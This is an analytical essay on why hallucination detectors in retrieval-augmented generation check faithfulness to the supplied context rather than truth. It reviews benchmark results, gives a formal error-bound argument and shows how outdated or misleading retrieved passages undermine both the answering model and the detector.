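| HaluEval | false answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

A detector that assigned scores at random would also flag about 95% of sound answers at this threshold, so the combination did no better than chance on HaluEval and only slightly better on RAGTruth. Embeddings alone did no better on HaluEval, even with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. This makes sense if embeddings mostly capture topic and wording. A sentence that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065 would then be about as similar to the source as one that gives the correct date, 1066.

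The one-word judge flagged only 7% of HaluEval's sound answers, but it also caught only 67% of the hallucinations, so comparing its false-alarm rate with the embeddings' 100% is unfair. Sinha estimates that if the embeddings' threshold were loosened to catch 67%, they would still wrongly flag about 78% of the sound answers, far more than the judge did.

I would not extend the result to NLI as readily as Sinha does.

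On HaluEval, a single NLI model wrongly flagged every answer that had no hallucination. A calibrated pair of NLI models reduced this to 57% while catching 93% of the hallucinations. Unlike embedding models, NLI models are also trained to detect a changed date.

Sinha describes HaluEval's hallucinations as real, but Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, class them as artificial because the model had been prompted to write incorrect answers. A detector they fine-tuned on HaluEval reached an F1 of 99.6%, so the dataset's false answers are easy to recognise with the right training. RAGTruth's errors arose naturally, so the 88% is more informative, although it is based on only 65 sound answers.

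### How well detectors do at their own task

Chen and colleagues built a harder benchmark, TRIVIA+, from 3,224 answers by three language models. The contexts average 9,300 characters, and the longest is 94,000. Annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and an answer counted as unfaithful if any of its sentences was contradicted or not mentioned. About 35% of the answers were unfaithful, but that isn't a typical rate, because the researchers selected questions where a model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer.

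The best detector was a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, which had an F1 of 0.694. Its recall was 82% and its precision 60%, so two in five of its flags were false alarms. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had an F1 of 0.663. Two years after Luna, both detectors still did worse on longer contexts. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on contexts over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504.

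These figures probably understate what is possible now, since the detectors ran on models from 2023 and 2024. People also find the task difficult. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence.

Human error also affects the older benchmark. Yu and colleagues had a language model audit 2,675 RAGTruth answers, and it disagreed with the original annotation on 1,546 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed every disagreement and found at least one hallucination in 676 answers, about a quarter of the total, where the original annotators had marked nothing. One answer says an illness affected "100 passengers and 5 crew", but the source reports 100 people in total, 95 passengers and 5 crew. Another changes a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe".

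The reviewers also developed a detector that they then tested on the new labels, so they had a stake in the results. Some of the labels they added depend on a strict reading, such as one for an answer that calls a country a "common route" when the source calls it the easiest one. But other evidence also suggests that the original labels missed errors. An earlier relabelling of 408 answers, called RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. *Just Ask Jev* also describes an answer labelled as clean that gives a death toll of 224, a figure absent from its source.

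Existing detectors miss a lot when tested on the new labels. LettuceDetect is an encoder that marks unsupported words, and Vectara sells a model that scores whole answers.

| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall, RAGTruth++ | Precision, all 2,675 answers | Recall, all 2,675 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| Vectara | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
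| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 86.1% | 63.0% | not reported | not reported |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |

Yu and colleagues report that RT4CHART scored an F1 of 0.776 on RAGTruth++, 83% higher than the best competing detector's 0.424. Most of that gain came from the language model, since a single prompt to GPT-4o mini already scored 0.727. RT4CHART's extra stages helped more with locating the unsupported words.

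The missing labels may have made some earlier scores too low and others too high. Some of the false alarms that lowered Luna's precision to 52.7% may have been hallucinations that the annotators missed. Parchiev and colleagues used the original annotations, so part of their fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's high AUROC may come from learning which errors the annotators tended to miss.

### What the commercial services test

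Microsoft built its groundedness detection on a language model fine-tuned for NLI, which classifies claims as entailed, refuted or neutral. Its reason was that asking a general model whether an answer was grounded missed too many ungrounded claims. Newer judge models have weakened that argument.

Microsoft's documentation says the detector's purpose is to make sure that responses are based on the source material the customer provides. Its definition of ungrounded information is confusing because it mixes being "non-factual" with departing from the source. Its advice to customers is clearer about the limits, because it leaves them responsible for whether their sources are true. They should keep their sources accurate and up to date, take version numbers from official release notes and compare historical material with trusted databases. For a related evaluator in its Foundry platform, Microsoft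 states that groundedness measures whether the retrieved context supports a response, as opposed to the response being plausible content from the model's parametric memory.

Google's service compares an "answer candidate" with up to 200 supplied texts and treats each sentence of the answer as one claim. A claim is grounded only if the texts entail all of it, so the sentence "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" is ungrounded even though only the year is wrong.

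The overall support score is roughly the share of claims that the texts support. In one of Google Cloud's examples, an answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* but says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. It scores 0.54. If the same error appeared among nine supported sentences, the score would be around 0.9, but Luna's minimum would still be low. Google also offers a separate score for each claim, which is better for catching single errors in long answers.

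Google's support score measures only how far a response agrees with texts the customer chooses. In its documentation, Google calls these texts "facts" and describes the score as indicating the response's "overall accuracy".

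## Why a check against the context cannot establish truth

A detector that never made a mistake about faithfulness would still make mistakes about truth. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The detector's output depends only on the question q, the context C and the answer y.
2. The same q, C and y can occur in two possible worlds, one where a claim in the answer is true and one where it is false.
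3. The detector therefore gives the same output in both worlds, and in one of them that output is wrong about the claim.

### One answer in two worlds

The first premise comes from how researchers define the task. Belikova and Rykov write a detector as a function d(x, y, E) of the input, the answer and the available evidence E. For a context-only detector, E is the context, so the state of the world is not among the inputs. Yu and colleagues restricted every detector they compared to the context, and adapted three that were not designed for this. They did this because the features of a subscription plan vary and change, so an answer about them should come from the company's documents, which an auditor can inspect, rather than from what a model has memorised.

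The two worlds in the second premise can be as ordinary as two consecutive days. Suppose someone asks how many countries use the euro, an undated page in the context gives the number as twenty, and the model answers "twenty". That answer was true on 31 December 2025 but false the next day, when Bulgaria adopted the euro. A context-only detector gives it the same score on both days because the question, context and answer are the same. The score can be right about faithfulness on both days, since the page supports the answer, but it can't be right about truth on both.

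A strict detector flags a claim that the context does not support, whether or not the claim is true. One such claim, in Yu and colleagues' free-trial example, is about priority email support. Two companies could have identical documents even if only one offered that support, and the detector would flag the claim for both.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true given q, C and y. The detector errs with probability 1 − p if it accepts the claim and p if it rejects the claim as false, so no detector limited to these inputs can err less often than min(p, 1 − p). Choosing at random doesn't help, because a detector that rejects the claim with probability r errs with probability rp + (1 − r)(1 − p), which lies between p and 1 − p.

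Suppose a service gives the euro answer 100 times from the same page, 80 times before Bulgaria joined and 20 times after, so p is 0.8. Without further information, the best anyone can do is accept the answer every time, which produces 20 errors. Rejecting it every time produces 80, and tossing a coin produces about 50.

The lowest possible error rate over a mixture of questions, contexts and answers is the average of min(p, 1 − p). Statisticians call this the Bayes error, and *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) gives the same formula for any problem with two possible labels.

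The bound is small when an operator's documents are nearly always right, because p is then close to 1 for supported claims and accepting them rarely causes an error. But a detector can have a low error rate and still miss every false claim. If p were 0.95 for every claim in some collection, the detector with the fewest errors would accept them all and be right 95% of the time.

### A perfect faithfulness detector on 100 claims

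Suppose the answers from a RAG system contain 100 claims, divided as in this invented example:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the context | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Not supported by the context | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

A perfect faithfulness detector flags all 25 unsupported claims and nothing else, so its precision and recall for closed-domain hallucination are both 100%. For open-domain hallucination, its precision is 40%, because only 10 of the 25 flagged claims are false. Its recall is 67%, because it finds 10 of the 15 false claims and misses the five that the context supports. Its AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.75, if a tie between a true and a false claim counts as half.

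When used to judge truth, this detector is wrong about 20 claims, with 15 false alarms and five misses. A detector that flagged nothing would be wrong about only 15. But the flags also catch 10 false claims, so they are worth using if missing a false claim does more than one and a half times as much harm as raising a false alarm. That might be the case in a hospital, but it might not be for a service that answers trivia questions.

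Real counts can be far less favourable. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) labelled claims for both truth and support. They took 76 questions, retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each and had four small language models, including Llama 3B Instruct, write long answers. Of the Llama model's claims, 91.0% were true, 5.8% were false and the rest were unverifiable. The passages did not support 62.6% of its claims. Even if all the false claims were among these, a perfect faithfulness detector used to find false claims would have a precision of only about 9%.

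This is an extreme case, because the prompt required the models to take half of their claims from their own knowledge. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-4o with web search assigned them and people rechecked only the claims it had marked false or unverifiable.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested whether unsupported claims with less support were more likely to be false. They used AlignScore, a model that estimates how well a text supports a claim. On Llama's answers, AlignScore separated supported claims from unsupported ones well, with an AUROC of 0.856. Among unsupported claims alone, its AUROC for identifying the false ones was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

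### If the context is accurate

A good objection is that if every statement in the context is true, a strict detector, which flags whatever the context does not entail, will flag every false claim. Everything that a true context entails is also true, so the context cannot support a false claim. Chen and colleagues make this assumption about their benchmark TRIVIA+, saying that unfaithful claims include all factual errors as long as the context is accurate.

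The reply is correct, and it works by assuming that the context is accurate. Under that assumption, any claim the context supports must be true, so p is 1 and the bound falls to zero. The assumption also excludes the euro example, because the page became inaccurate when Bulgaria adopted the euro.

If the context neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the claim could be true or false even when the context is accurate. For example, a company's documents can be accurate without mentioning email support, whether or not the company offers it. Chen and colleagues accept that some unfaithful claims are true. They include true claims that contradict the context, which are possible only if the context is inaccurate.

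The next table applies this to the 100 claims. For the accurate context, suppose someone corrects the five errors in the documents and the model copies the corrections. That leaves 10 false claims, all unsupported, of which we assume four contradict the context and six are additions. The empty-context case keeps the original 100 claims but has no passages.

| Context | What the detector flags | False claims in total | Claims flagged | Precision | Recall |
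|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains five errors | all unsupported claims | 15 | 25 | 40% | 67% |
| Accurate | all unsupported claims | 10 | 25 | 40% | 100% |
| Accurate | contradictions only | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Empty | all unsupported claims | 15 | 100 | 15% | 100% |
| Empty | contradictions only | 15 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

Correcting the documents raises the strict detector's recall to 100%, but 15 of its 25 flags are still false alarms. Perfect recall is worth little by itself, as the case of an empty context shows. An empty context contains no false statements, so it is accurate in the sense that the reply requires. Given that context, the strict detector flags every claim, true or false, so an operator learns nothing from the flags.

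When the context is accurate, flagging only contradictions removes the false alarms, because any claim that contradicts a true statement is false. But it misses false claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts, and these can make up most of the errors. In Fadeeva and colleagues' data, fewer than 5% of claims contradicted the passages, although well over half lacked support.

If the context is wrong, a strict detector may flag correct statements and miss errors that the context consistently supports. Yu and colleagues list both failures among the limitations of their own method. Bad passages can also mislead the language model that writes the answer. *FAITH* (2026) describes a "Misleading Override", in which one model answered a question correctly, and a second model, given retrieved passages that contradicted the answer, changed it to a wrong one. If those passages supported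 the new answer, a context-only detector would have flagged the correct answer and accepted the wrong one. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geography questions, labels each claim by both source and correctness, partly to expose models that accept a false premise.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested how false passages affect AlignScore, which measures how well a passage supports an answer. For four sets of short factual questions, they had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as a different date or place. They then ranked the answers by AlignScore and checked how much discarding the lowest-scoring ones improved the accuracy of the rest. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. The ratio was already low with the original passages, at 0.21, and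 fell to −0.03 with the altered ones, so ranking answers by their support was no better than ranking them at random.

A detector that only compares an answer with its context can't establish whether the context is accurate, because that also depends on facts about the world. The operator has to check the context against other evidence.

Context-only detectors can flag open-domain hallucinations, but they cannot identify them as false unless an accurate context contradicts them. A strict detector flags many false claims, and a perfect one with an accurate context flags them all. But a detector gives true and false additions the same flag, and it doesn't flag a false claim that the context supports. The common claim that these detectors cannot "catch" open-domain hallucinations is therefore correct only if "catch" means "identify as false".

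### Knowledge in the detector's weights

One objection to the first premise is that the judge's output may depend on more than q, C and y, because a judge such as GPT-4o has learned a great deal about the world from its training text. If the Battle of Hastings had taken place in 1065, the training text would have given that date, and the judge would have different weights. The weights therefore carry information about which world is actual. A judge that has learned the correct date can reject 1065 even when the source supports it.

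Let θ be the judge's weights and p_θ the probability that the claim is true given q, C, y and θ. The lowest possible error rate then becomes the average of min(p_θ, 1 − p_θ). Extra information can't raise this average and can lower it a great deal.

How much it does so depends on what the judge has learned. For the date of a famous battle, p_θ will be close to 0 or 1. For email support at a small company, the training text probably contained nothing relevant, so p_θ is about the same as p and the original bound still applies. Knowledge also goes out of date. A judge whose training ended in 2024 had the same weights on 31 December 2025 as on the following day, so it would give the euro answer the same score on both days.

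Fadeeva and colleagues removed the passages and measured the probability that Llama 3B Instruct assigned to the wording of each claim. Among unsupported claims, this probability picked out the false ones with an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.477 for AlignScore. This gives a rough idea of the possible gain from using a model's own information. Even a small model contains some information that the context lacks, but an AUROC of 0.667 is far from reliable.

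Belyi and colleagues write that Luna, their small encoder, "lacks the necessary world knowledge to detect open domain hallucinations" because of its size. For such uses, it relies on a high-quality retriever to supply the missing knowledge, which amounts to improving the context because the model's parameters can't help.

The encoder's size is probably only part of the explanation. During training, Belyi and colleagues sometimes removed documents from the context or inserted others, and adjusted the labels to match. The same true answer could be labelled as supported in one example and unsupported in another. This is good training for a faithfulness detector, but the model also learns that an answer's truth does not determine its label. A much larger encoder trained this way might store more facts about the world and still make little use of them.

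Large models used as judges draw on their own knowledge, sometimes against instructions. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to grade answers against a reference answer. They then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one that conflicted with the models' own knowledge. Half of the answers matched the new reference and half did not, so random guessing would score 50%.

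| Judge | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

These figures are for school-level science questions. Each wrong reference was another answer from the same dataset. The judges erred mainly by rejecting answers that matched the reference they were given. When the researchers used a wrong reference that the judge believed, the drop almost disappeared. This strongly suggests that the judges' own beliefs caused the drop, although a one-line reference answer is much simpler than a retrieved context.

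When GPT-4o departed from its instruction to use only the reference, it rejected falsehoods that the reference supported. That can help catch false answers, but the judge was relying on what it had learned in training, which is not always right. It could just as easily reject a correct answer based on a document newer than its training. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference. The more closely a judge follows an instruction to use only the supplied text, the better it fits the first premise, and the less its training can help determine whether an answer is true.

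Newer judges may not all follow the supplied text so closely. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when grading, and it suggests that stronger models may be worse. Its evidence is that GPT-5.2's performance fell steeply on tasks requiring its own knowledge when the supplied text contradicted that knowledge. Grading an answer against a reference requires the model to rely on the supplied text instead, so this result is only indirect evidence about judges.

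An operator can also instruct a judge model to use what it learned in training as well as the context. The judge is then no longer a context-only detector, and its accuracy has to be measured by how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a separate theorem about whether a detector could learn the truth from examples. It treats the set of correct statements as an unknown "language" from a known collection of candidates. The detector receives more and more correct statements and must eventually settle whether a model produces only correct ones. This is impossible for most collections of interest, but it becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives incorrect statements labelled as such.

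This result does not contradict the two-worlds argument, because labelled falsehoods give the detector information about the world beyond q, C and y. The theorem also assumes that the set of correct statements stays fixed, and it guarantees success only after a finite but unknown number of examples. The guarantee does not cover facts that change after training ends.

### Clues in the answer itself

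Some answers contradict themselves. If an answer dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066 in one sentence and to 1065 in another, at least one of the dates is wrong. The second premise fails for the answer as a whole, since no possible world makes all of it true. A detector could flag the answer without any context or knowledge of history. The same goes for an answer that says someone born in 1900 died in 1950 at the age of 60.

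This is a narrow exception. The contradiction doesn't show which date is wrong, so the argument still applies to each date separately. An answer that gives 1065 throughout is consistent, and an answer with only one claim usually can't contradict itself. Some detectors instead look for disagreement among several answers to the same question. Belikova and Rykov caution that consistency is "only an indirect proxy for factual support".

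False answers might also have a recognisable style, such as being vaguer than true ones or oddly specific. These clues are consistent with both premises, because the wording is part of y and the bound already accounts for it. If answers in a certain style are usually false, then p is low for them, and a detector can reject them with few errors. But the same wording can be true in one world and false in another. In the euro example, style can't help because the true answer and the false one are the same word.

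How well style distinguishes false answers from correct ones seems to depend on where the false answers came from. Chen and colleagues embedded examples from three benchmarks with an NLI encoder and plotted them in two dimensions. HaluEval's artificial false answers were separate from the correct ones, while the natural hallucinations in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the correct answers. Their fine-tuned Mistral model was nearly perfect on HaluEval, but its F1 was only 67.1% on RAGTruth and about the same on TRIVIA+.

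These scores don't isolate the effect of style, because the Mistral model also read the context, and RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ label faithfulness instead of truth. Those two sets also have a smaller share of hallucinated answers, which tends to lower F1. Still, a gap of more than 30 points suggests that a detector trained on falsehoods produced on request may have learned to recognise their style, which would help much less in detecting a model's ordinary mistakes.

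## How the detector depends on the retriever

An operator who uses a context-only detector to look for false claims relies on the retriever to supply the passages that settle them. A short calculation shows how much. Let r be the evidence recall, the share of claims for which the retriever returns the passage that settles the claim. With that passage in the context, the detector flags a share s of the false claims and a share f of the true ones. Without it, the two-worlds argument applies, and the detector flags the same share u of both. Over all claims, it therefore flags

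- a share rs + (1 − r)u of the false claims, and
- a share rf + (1 − r)u of the true claims.

Subtracting one rate from the other cancels the terms in u and leaves a gap of r(s − f). With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the gap is 0.72 when r = 0.9 and 0.40 when r = 0.5. Flagging at random gives a gap of 0, and a perfect truth detector has a gap of 1. For a detector that only flags or passes claims, the AUROC is (1 + gap)/2, so lowering the recall r from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.70, even though the detector is the same.

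Although u has no effect on the gap, it determines which mistakes the detector makes. It is close to 1 for a strict detector and close to 0 for one that flags only contradictions. The last column of the table assumes that 15% of all claims are false.

| Evidence recall r | Detector | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | strict (u = 1) | 91% | 19% | 46% |
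| 0.9 | contradictions only (u = 0) | 81% | 9% | 61% |
| 0.5 | strict (u = 1) | 95% | 55% | 23% |
| 0.5 | contradictions only (u = 0) | 45% | 5% | 61% |

When retrieval is poor, the strict detector raises more false alarms. The other detector's flags stay as precise as before, but it misses more than half of the false claims.

The calculation assumes that recall is the same for true and false claims, but a collection can easily contain a sentence that supports a true claim and nothing about an invented one. If recall is r_T for true claims and r_F for false ones, the gap becomes r_F(s − u) + r_T(u − f). With r_T = 0.9 and r_F = 0.5, the gap is 0.76 for the strict detector and 0.36 for the contradiction detector. The strict detector depends mainly on retrieving support for true claims, because it flags a false claim whether it finds a contradiction or nothing at all, while the contradiction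 detector depends on retrieving passages that refute false claims.

Two more assumptions are doubtful in practice. A judge that draws on its training may flag more false claims than true ones even without evidence, which would widen the gap. Both s and f may also get worse as the retriever returns more text.

### Passages that support a false claim

So far, every returned passage has been accurate. Now let m be the share of claims for which the retriever returns a false passage on the point in question. An old page that gives the number of euro countries as twenty supports the false answer "twenty" and contradicts the true answer "twenty-one". The detector treats the false claim as it would normally treat a true one, and flags it at rate f. It flags the true claim at rate s. The overall rates become rs + mf + (1 − r − m)u for false claims and rf + ms + (1 − r − m)u for true ones, and the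 gap is

(r − m)(s − f).

Losing a good passage lowers r, but replacing it with a false one also raises m, so the gap shrinks by twice as much. If the retriever returns false passages as often as good ones, the gap is zero, however well the detector checks answers against them. This fits what happened to AlignScore's ranking in Fadeeva and colleagues' test with altered passages.

### When the passage is missing

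*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) tests how a faithfulness detector responds to several retrieval failures. The detector, also called LatentAudit, averages the answering model's internal activations for eight important tokens of the answer into a vector a, converts the retrieved evidence into a vector e of the same length, and calculates the distance D = √((a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e)). The matrix Σ describes how such vectors normally vary, so an unusual difference counts for more than a common one. If D exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the answer.

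The researchers took 400 faithful answers from each of two datasets and paired each answer with different kinds of evidence. In one example, the answer is always that a therapy reduces mortality, and the threshold is about 5.4.

| Evidence | Type | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The therapy significantly reduced mortality | faithful | 3.2 |
| The therapy had no effect on mortality | contradiction | 7.8 |
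| Patients received a placebo | retrieval miss | 8.5 |
| The study evaluated the therapy in 100 patients | partial support | 5.9 |

The next table shows how well the detector separated faithful answers from each of the other types. Each entry is the range of AUROC across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Compared with faithful answers | Medical questions | Multi-step Wikipedia questions |
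|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 0.994–0.998 | 0.986–0.993 |
| Retrieval misses | 0.954–0.971 | 0.965–0.976 |
| Partial support | 0.922–0.976 | 0.821–0.855 |

These are good results for a faithfulness detector, but a high score on retrieval misses is a drawback when the goal is to detect false answers. The answer about the therapy does not become false when the retriever returns the passage about placebos. A detector that reliably flags it in that case has a u close to 1 and will flag true answers whenever the retriever fails. Yu, Xing and Han say that LatentAudit checks whether an answer agrees with the retrieved evidence, not whether that evidence is true.

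Missing evidence also affects detectors that rely on the answering model's uncertainty. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) found that a model given poor evidence can answer from internal knowledge and assign a high probability to an unsupported claim.

### True passages about something else

A retriever is more likely to return related passages than nothing. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a user asks how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages cover 2018 but do not mention fundraising, and the model replies that the company raised nothing. *CLADE* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which accurate but overly general passages can lead a model to answer when it should abstain.

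In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) created such passages deliberately. They rewrote benchmark questions so that the answers changed, then supplemented the search results for the original questions with true documents that answered the rewritten ones. For example, an agent looking for the official Best Picture winner might find a true statement about the film the presenters announced first.

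Across three models and four benchmarks, the added documents lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average. The largest drop was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch, which gave the rewritten question's answer in 27% of its runs on that benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points on the same benchmark, and in a sample of 100 runs it opened an added document twice, compared with 74 times for Tongyi. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose by 9.3 points, partly because it used a neighbouring answer as a clue. Instructing GPT-5 mini to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports reduced how often it adopted the wrong answers from 20.7% to 14.3%.

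A context-only detector can in principle catch this kind of error, because a passage about the film first announced does not entail anything about the official winner. But it has to detect one differing condition among many matching words. Partial support, the closest case in the LatentAudit tests, was the hardest type for all four models on the multi-step questions, but for only two of them on the medical questions.

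### Outdated and altered passages

Close reading does not help when the passage is wrong. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had been reversed. Supplying the old document flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Explicitly instructing the models to follow the document raised the figures to 66% and 75%. Operators often give that instruction to prevent closed-domain hallucination, but in these cases it produces false answers that are faithful to the document.

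Sometimes the retriever returns both the old and the new version. In tests on changing software facts, *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that a plain RAG system gave the superseded value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer. Removing old values from the store before retrieval cut this to 3% or less. Given both versions, a detector like Luna would accept either value, because support in one window is enough. RT4CHART's first stage would reject both, because each value conflicts with one of the chunks.

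Telling the model to abstain when its evidence is inadequate can fail when a retrieved passage is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with five passages per question and created misleading contexts by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The instruction failed on these contexts, although, as *CLADE* notes, it worked when the passage was missing. A model can detect a missing passage from the context, but nothing in the text of a well-made false passage marks it as false.

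### Evidence buried in a long context

An operator can raise r by retrieving more passages, but the detector then has more to read. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of longer contexts in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* by hiding the evidence for a claim in unrelated text about llamas. They tested five models with contexts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and placed the evidence at eleven positions from beginning to end.

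Accuracy generally fell in longer contexts and was lowest when the evidence was somewhere in the middle. On a set of Wikipedia claims, Llama 3.1 70B was right 62% of the time without evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. When the evidence came 70% of the way through the context, accuracy was 83% at 2,000 tokens but 64% at 8,000, barely higher than without evidence. With the evidence at the start, length made almost no difference. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, varied much less. The filler around the evidence was text about llamas. Real retrieved passages resemble the evidence more closely, so they may be more distracting.

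The models in this experiment judged truth, but every faithfulness detector that Chen and colleagues tested had the same trouble with long contexts.

Retrieving more passages is therefore worthwhile only if r rises by a larger factor than s − f falls. If fetching twenty passages instead of five raises r from 0.6 to 0.75 but lowers s − f from 0.8 to 0.6, the gap shrinks from 0.48 to 0.45.

### The blind spot that the generator and detector share

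In most RAG systems, the detector checks the answer against the same passages the model used to write it. A retrieval failure can therefore both cause an error and keep the detector from catching it.

Suppose a retriever returns a correct passage for 80 of 100 questions, an outdated one for 10 and nothing useful for 10. The model copies whatever answer it finds. When it finds none, it answers from memory and is right half the time. It makes 15 errors, ten copied from outdated passages and five from memory. A perfect faithfulness detector flags all ten answers from memory, five of which are wrong. It misses the ten copied errors because the retrieved passages support them.

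With r = 0.8, m = 0.1, s = 1 and f = 0, the formula predicts a gap of 0.70, but the actual gap is 5/15 − 5/85, or about 0.27. The formula overestimates the gap because it assumes that false passages are spread evenly over true and false claims, whereas a shared retriever concentrates them on the false ones.

A second retriever of the same quality, failing independently, would let a strict detector flag nine of the ten copied errors, but it would also cause false alarms on 16 of the 80 correct answers that the model had copied. The two retrievers are unlikely to fail independently if they search the same collection, because neither can find the new page if nobody has added it. A different collection may therefore help more than a different search method. This is why fact-checking systems that run their own searches can avoid part of the problem.

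*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models shared blind spots by giving each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. The probability that a wrong answer passes k checks is then the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers. If α is 0.1 for every wrong answer, two checks let through 1% of them. If one wrong answer in ten always passes and the rest never do, the average α is still 0.1, but 10% get through no matter how many checks are run. The paper concludes that a checker's error rate has to be measured on the generator's own mistakes, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss those.

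### Retrieved evidence against the right evidence

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured how much retrieval limits fact-checking. They ran nine systems on four datasets. The systems ranged from random guessing to SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, the two highest-ranked entries in a 2025 competition. TF-IDF, the simplest serious search method, ranks documents by the words they share with the claim. The table shows the share of relevant documents each method found.

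| Dataset | TF-IDF, top 5 | TF-IDF, top 20 | SANCTUARY, top 5 | AIC CTU, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC: real-world claims, web pages | 13% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| SciFact: expert-written claims, 5,000 abstracts | 22% | 81% | 65% | 73% |
| ClimateCheck: social media posts, 394,000 abstracts | 8% | 21% | 12% | 10% |
| ClimateFEVER: climate claims, Wikipedia | 14% | 34% | 19% | 24% |

These shares only approximate r. If a claim needs three documents and the retriever finds only two, the claim remains unsettled, so r would be lower than the share for such claims. A different document might also settle a claim, which would make r higher. Even so, outside SciFact most of the relevant material never reached the judge.

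Replacing the retrieved documents with evidence that annotators had chosen raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B by 14 to 22 points. Retrieved evidence was sometimes worse than none. On ClimateCheck, it lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 52.6% to 28.2% and the 70B model's from 53.9% to 34.5%. The ClimateCheck posts use slang and hashtags that rarely appear in scientific abstracts, so the search often returned irrelevant abstracts.

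A stronger model did not solve the problem. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved by TF-IDF | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The table supports a slightly different reading, at least for Claude, since bad evidence hurt it much more than good evidence helped. With the evidence annotators chose, Claude judged only four more claims correctly on AVeriTeC, and one more on ClimateCheck, than it did with no evidence. Claude may have recognised some of the AVeriTeC claims from published fact-checks. It may also have answered "not enough information" when the retrieved passages were poor, which would be reasonable but counts as an error if the claim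 has a definite label.

The ClimateCheck labels are also partly predictable from the wording of the posts. The best system on that dataset, a small model trained on the claims without any evidence, reached 61.8%.

### The same claims in small and large collections

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims twice with the same model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which read at most eight passages per claim. The first time, the retriever searched small stores built from the annotators' evidence, such as 46 passages for the FEVER claims. The second time, it searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for the AVeriTeC claims, large collections of archived web pages.

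| Claims | Accuracy, small store | Accuracy, full collection | Complete evidence reached the judge, small store | Complete evidence reached the judge, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 65 of 66 | 54 of 66 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 62 of 62 | 55 of 62 |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 99 of 100 | 6 of 99 |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The last two AVeriTeC counts are not comparable, because the small stores held answers written by the annotators, while the full collections held the web pages the annotators had cited. An annotator's answer can state the conclusion outright, which may also have inflated the gains that Usmanova and colleagues found on this dataset.

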